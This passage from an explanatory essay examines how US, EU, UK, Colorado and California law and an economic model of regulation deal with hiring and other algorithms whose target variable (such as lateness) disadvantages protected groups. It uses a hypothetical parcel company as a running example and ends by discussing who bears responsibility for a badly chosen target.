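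The opinion makes each of the three steps harder for applicants. First, they must show that the practice itself caused the gap, rather than external factors, and the parcel company could blame housing and bus routes. This legal version of the objection that the world is biased fits poorly with *Griggs*, since Duke Power had not caused the unequal schooling that made its diploma rule exclude Black applicants. At the second step, the employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and ranking by lateness easily meets that standard. At the third, the alternative must serve the employer's purpose "just as well", taking cost into account. Predicting parcels instead of lateness might still pass that test if the company's purpose is to sort parcels. Even on this strict reading, applicants can challenge a target that misstates the company's goal,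 but they have almost no chance of challenging the goal itself if the company pursues it exactly.

The opinion also treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under this reasoning, a company that switched targets to hire more Black staff would be at legal risk, even if it ended up with the same model as a company that safely switched targets to sort more parcels. An employer that searched many targets for the one with the smallest racial gap would also be at risk.

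The EEOC has begun to withdraw its guidance. On June 30 it rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), and former agency leaders called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records. The agency has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the Uniform Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding them would also remove the rule about validating tests against lateness.

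The Justice Department's opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private claims or claims under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Rejected applicants can still sue, and the courts will decide whether the department is right. But without the EEOC's help, applicants have to find out for themselves what the model predicted, and companies have little reason to tell them.

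### Indirect discrimination in Europe

EU and UK law make a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and organisations can rarely justify it. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. To justify such a rule under EU law, an organisation must show that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, the rule must be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

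If the parcel company were in Leeds, the applicants would again identify the ranking by lateness and show that it disadvantages their group, but they would not have to explain why it does. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority staff failed a promotion test more often, for reasons nobody knew, and the UK Supreme Court held that they did not need to prove the reason. This helps people who face a complicated model. The company would then have to state its aim, such as starting shifts on time, and show that the ranking advances that aim and that less harmful means, such as staggered shifts, would not be enough.

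British courts also weigh the importance of the aim against the harm to the group. A company can therefore lose even if no alternative would serve its aim equally well, which makes British law better suited than the American test to challenging the goal itself. Courts do not accept saving money alone as a justification, though an organisation can cite its need to live within its means. The imaginary clinic owner who turned away severely ill patients to save an extra $2,000 would probably lose if the excluded group shared a protected trait.

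Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that most anti-discrimination statutes protect only certain characteristics, such as skin colour, and do not apply when an AI system sorts people into new classes unrelated to those characteristics. If a college uses scholarships to attract wealthy students, poor applicants who are harmed may have no claim unless they can show an effect by race or another protected trait. He recommends considering rules for each sector, because different values are at stake in hiring, policing and insurance.

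### Whether duties about data reach the objective

Newer laws on automated decisions often concern data, so critics could object that they miss bias in the objective. Colorado's new law supports the objection. It drops the duty of care, risk-management programme and impact assessments that the state's 2024 AI Act imposed, according to Ogletree Deakins. A federal court blocked enforcement of the old act in April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), and the governor signed the new one on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

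Colorado's new law covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), says that developers must describe the software's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. The summary does not mention the target variable. People who get an adverse decision can ask for an explanation, correct factual errors in their personal data and request a human review.

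Most of this is of little use to the rejected parcel sorters. Their data contain no errors, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the right of correction does not extend to predictions and scores. A human reviewer could help, but only if allowed to question whether lateness should decide the matter. A reviewer who merely checks the applicant's address will confirm the score. Enforcement may not help either, because the attorney general has said that the early focus will be on "egregious and intentional violations", and choosing a target because the records were convenient is hardly egregious. Crenshaw (2026) reports this statement in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* and objects, on behalf of American businesses, that the promise is not binding.

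California's rules, which start on the same day, address the objective more directly. Zweifel-Keegan explains that people can learn the specific purpose of a system and how it produced its output. Businesses must let people opt out or appeal to a human, but a hiring tool can be exempt if it only assesses ability to perform, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. To qualify, the parcel company would have to show that predicted lateness measures the ability to sort parcels. However, the rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, and only when software substantially replaces human judgment, so they do not cover a company whose recruiter properly reviews each ranking.

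The EU's AI Act is harder to classify. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Because this wording covers what the data lead to, a provider arguably has to deal with indirect discrimination under Article 10 even if the system's training labels are accurate. On a narrow reading, the parcel company's records have no bias to find, because every late arrival is recorded correctly.

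*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives this broader reading some support. It proposes a "Data Bias Profile" for documenting biases under the Act and similar rules, uses "labels" and "target variables" interchangeably, and cites the hospital cost study as an example of label bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius, by contrast, lists the definition of the target variable separately from faults in the training data. Under his classification, someone could examine the data thoroughly without questioning the target.

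Ceccon and colleagues also tested which data faults matter most. Using seven data sets on subjects such as income, reoffending and skin disease, they removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how well the other inputs revealed group membership. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Missing people did less harm than researchers commonly assume, while wrong labels combined with inputs that revealed group membership could do far more. A regulator who only counts how many women or older people a data set contains is therefore checking for the less important fault.

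But these experiments take the original labels as the truth. If the target was wrong from the start, the training and test data share the fault, and the comparison cannot reveal it. The Data Bias Profile has a related limitation because it is designed to work without information from outside the data set. That makes it easier to use, but Obermeyer and colleagues needed illness records as well as bills to show what was wrong with predicting cost.

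Article 9 of the AI Act contains a wider duty to manage risks, which fits the choice of objective better. A provider who knows that a target will disadvantage one group knows of a risk, whether or not it counts as a fault in the data. The weakness is that providers describe their own systems. A provider who says that a product forecasts medical costs may see little risk in it, while one who says that it finds patients in need of care has to ask whether cost is a good measure of need. Indirect discrimination law does not depend on these descriptions, because a claim starts from the rule that an organisation applied and the people it disadvantaged.

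### An economic model of regulation

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) analyse what a regulator should require companies to disclose in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. Their model separates what society wants from what a firm wants. People belong to group 0 or to a disadvantaged group 1 and have characteristics $w$. A decision rule $t(g,w)$ gives the probability of selecting someone from group $g$ with those characteristics, $P(g,w)$ is the share of such people in the population, and $\theta(g,w)$ is their average value on the outcome that matters, such as productivity. Society wants to maximise

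$$\sum_{g,w} \psi_g\,\theta(g,w)\,t(g,w)\,P(g,w)$$

while a firm maximises the same sum with its own weights $\lambda_g$ in place of $\psi_g$. A firm is discriminatory if $\lambda_0 > \lambda_1$. If society's weights are 1 and 1.5, a person from group 1 with a predicted productivity of 0.6 counts as 0.9 and comes ahead of someone from group 0 with 0.8.

Rambachan and colleagues prove that a government that makes the decisions itself should train the most accurate model it can, however much it cares about equality, and express that concern through different cut-offs for the two groups. This holds even if the recorded outcome is a biased measure of the one that matters, as long as the government has some idea of how the two are related. A hospital that knew how much less it spent on Black patients than on equally ill White ones could convert its cost scores into estimates of illness. But it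 would have to use race openly in individual decisions, which American law often forbids.

In a harder case, a government regulates private firms, some of them prejudiced, and can control only which characteristics they use. If it allows more characteristics, unprejudiced firms predict better, but prejudiced firms gain more ways to screen out group 1. With human decision makers, the government cannot tell whether a firm uses a characteristic because it predicts productivity or because it reveals group membership. It can tell if the firm uses an algorithm and discloses its training data, training procedure and decision rule. The government can then ban group membership and allow exactly the characteristics that predict the outcome. In the model, prejudiced firms must then select the same people as unprejudiced firms, and discrimination falls to zero. If firms disclose only the decision rule,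 the government is no better off than it was with human decision makers.

This is a good argument for disclosing more than most current laws require, but it does not cover a badly chosen target, because the model assumes that the firm and society value the same outcome $\theta$ and differ only in the weights they give to groups. If the parcel company disclosed everything, an audit would confirm that distance from the depot predicts lateness, and a regulator following the model would allow the company to use it. Discrimination would be zero by the model's measure, but the company would still hire 70 white applicants and 30 Black ones.

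The model would need a separate outcome for the firm, say $\theta_F$, to represent such a case. Full disclosure would still help, since the training data would show that the company predicted lateness rather than parcels sorted. But the regulator would also need to know the company's goal and why it chose that target, and neither is in the data file. Colorado's law requires much less than even the original model does.

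### Who answers for a specification

Suppose the parcel company's managers asked a software firm to find "reliable staff". The firm used lateness as the measure of reliability because time clocks record it, and the company's recruiters used the scores without asking what they predicted. The client set the goal, the developer chose how to measure it, and the deployer applied the system to people. Here the client and the deployer are the same company, but a head office could also set a goal for local branches to carry out.

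Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that an organisation adopting AI rarely makes all the relevant decisions about it, since others have often made important choices before the purchase. The effects of those choices may appear only once the system is in use. Title VII mainly covers employers, employment agencies and unions, so applicants would ordinarily sue the parcel company, but developers may also face claims. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, to pursue a discrimination claim against the software company Workday on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers who used its screening tools.

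Colorado's new law divides liability for claims under the state's anti-discrimination laws between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. As Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* explains, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. Deployers remain liable for their own actions. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, so a large software company cannot shift all the risk to small employers. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that these rules may lead companies to adopt the safeguards that the law no longer requires. That seems plausible, since a developer who may have to defend a target in court has a reason to test it first.

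Under such a rule, fault depends a lot on how the developer describes the product. If the developer's manual states that the score predicts lateness and does not measure job performance, an employer who uses it to find the best workers bears most of the fault. If the developer advertises the score for that purpose, the developer shares the fault. The hospital software was a product for choosing patients who needed extra care, so the company that chose to predict cost would share responsibility with hospitals that never asked what the score meant.

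It seems fair to hold people responsible for the choices they made if they could have discovered the effects. Managers should be responsible for the goal even if they never saw the code. A developer should be responsible for a target that misses the goal, particularly when only the developer has the data to test it. A deployer should be responsible for using a target where it does not fit. In practice, the developer will say that the client approved the target, and the client will say that nobody explained it. A pipeline card signed by both would settle many of these disputes. The card would matter less when the target matches the goal exactly and the goal itself harms people. The client is then mainly responsible, though a developer who understood the goal and built the system anyway shares some of the responsibility.
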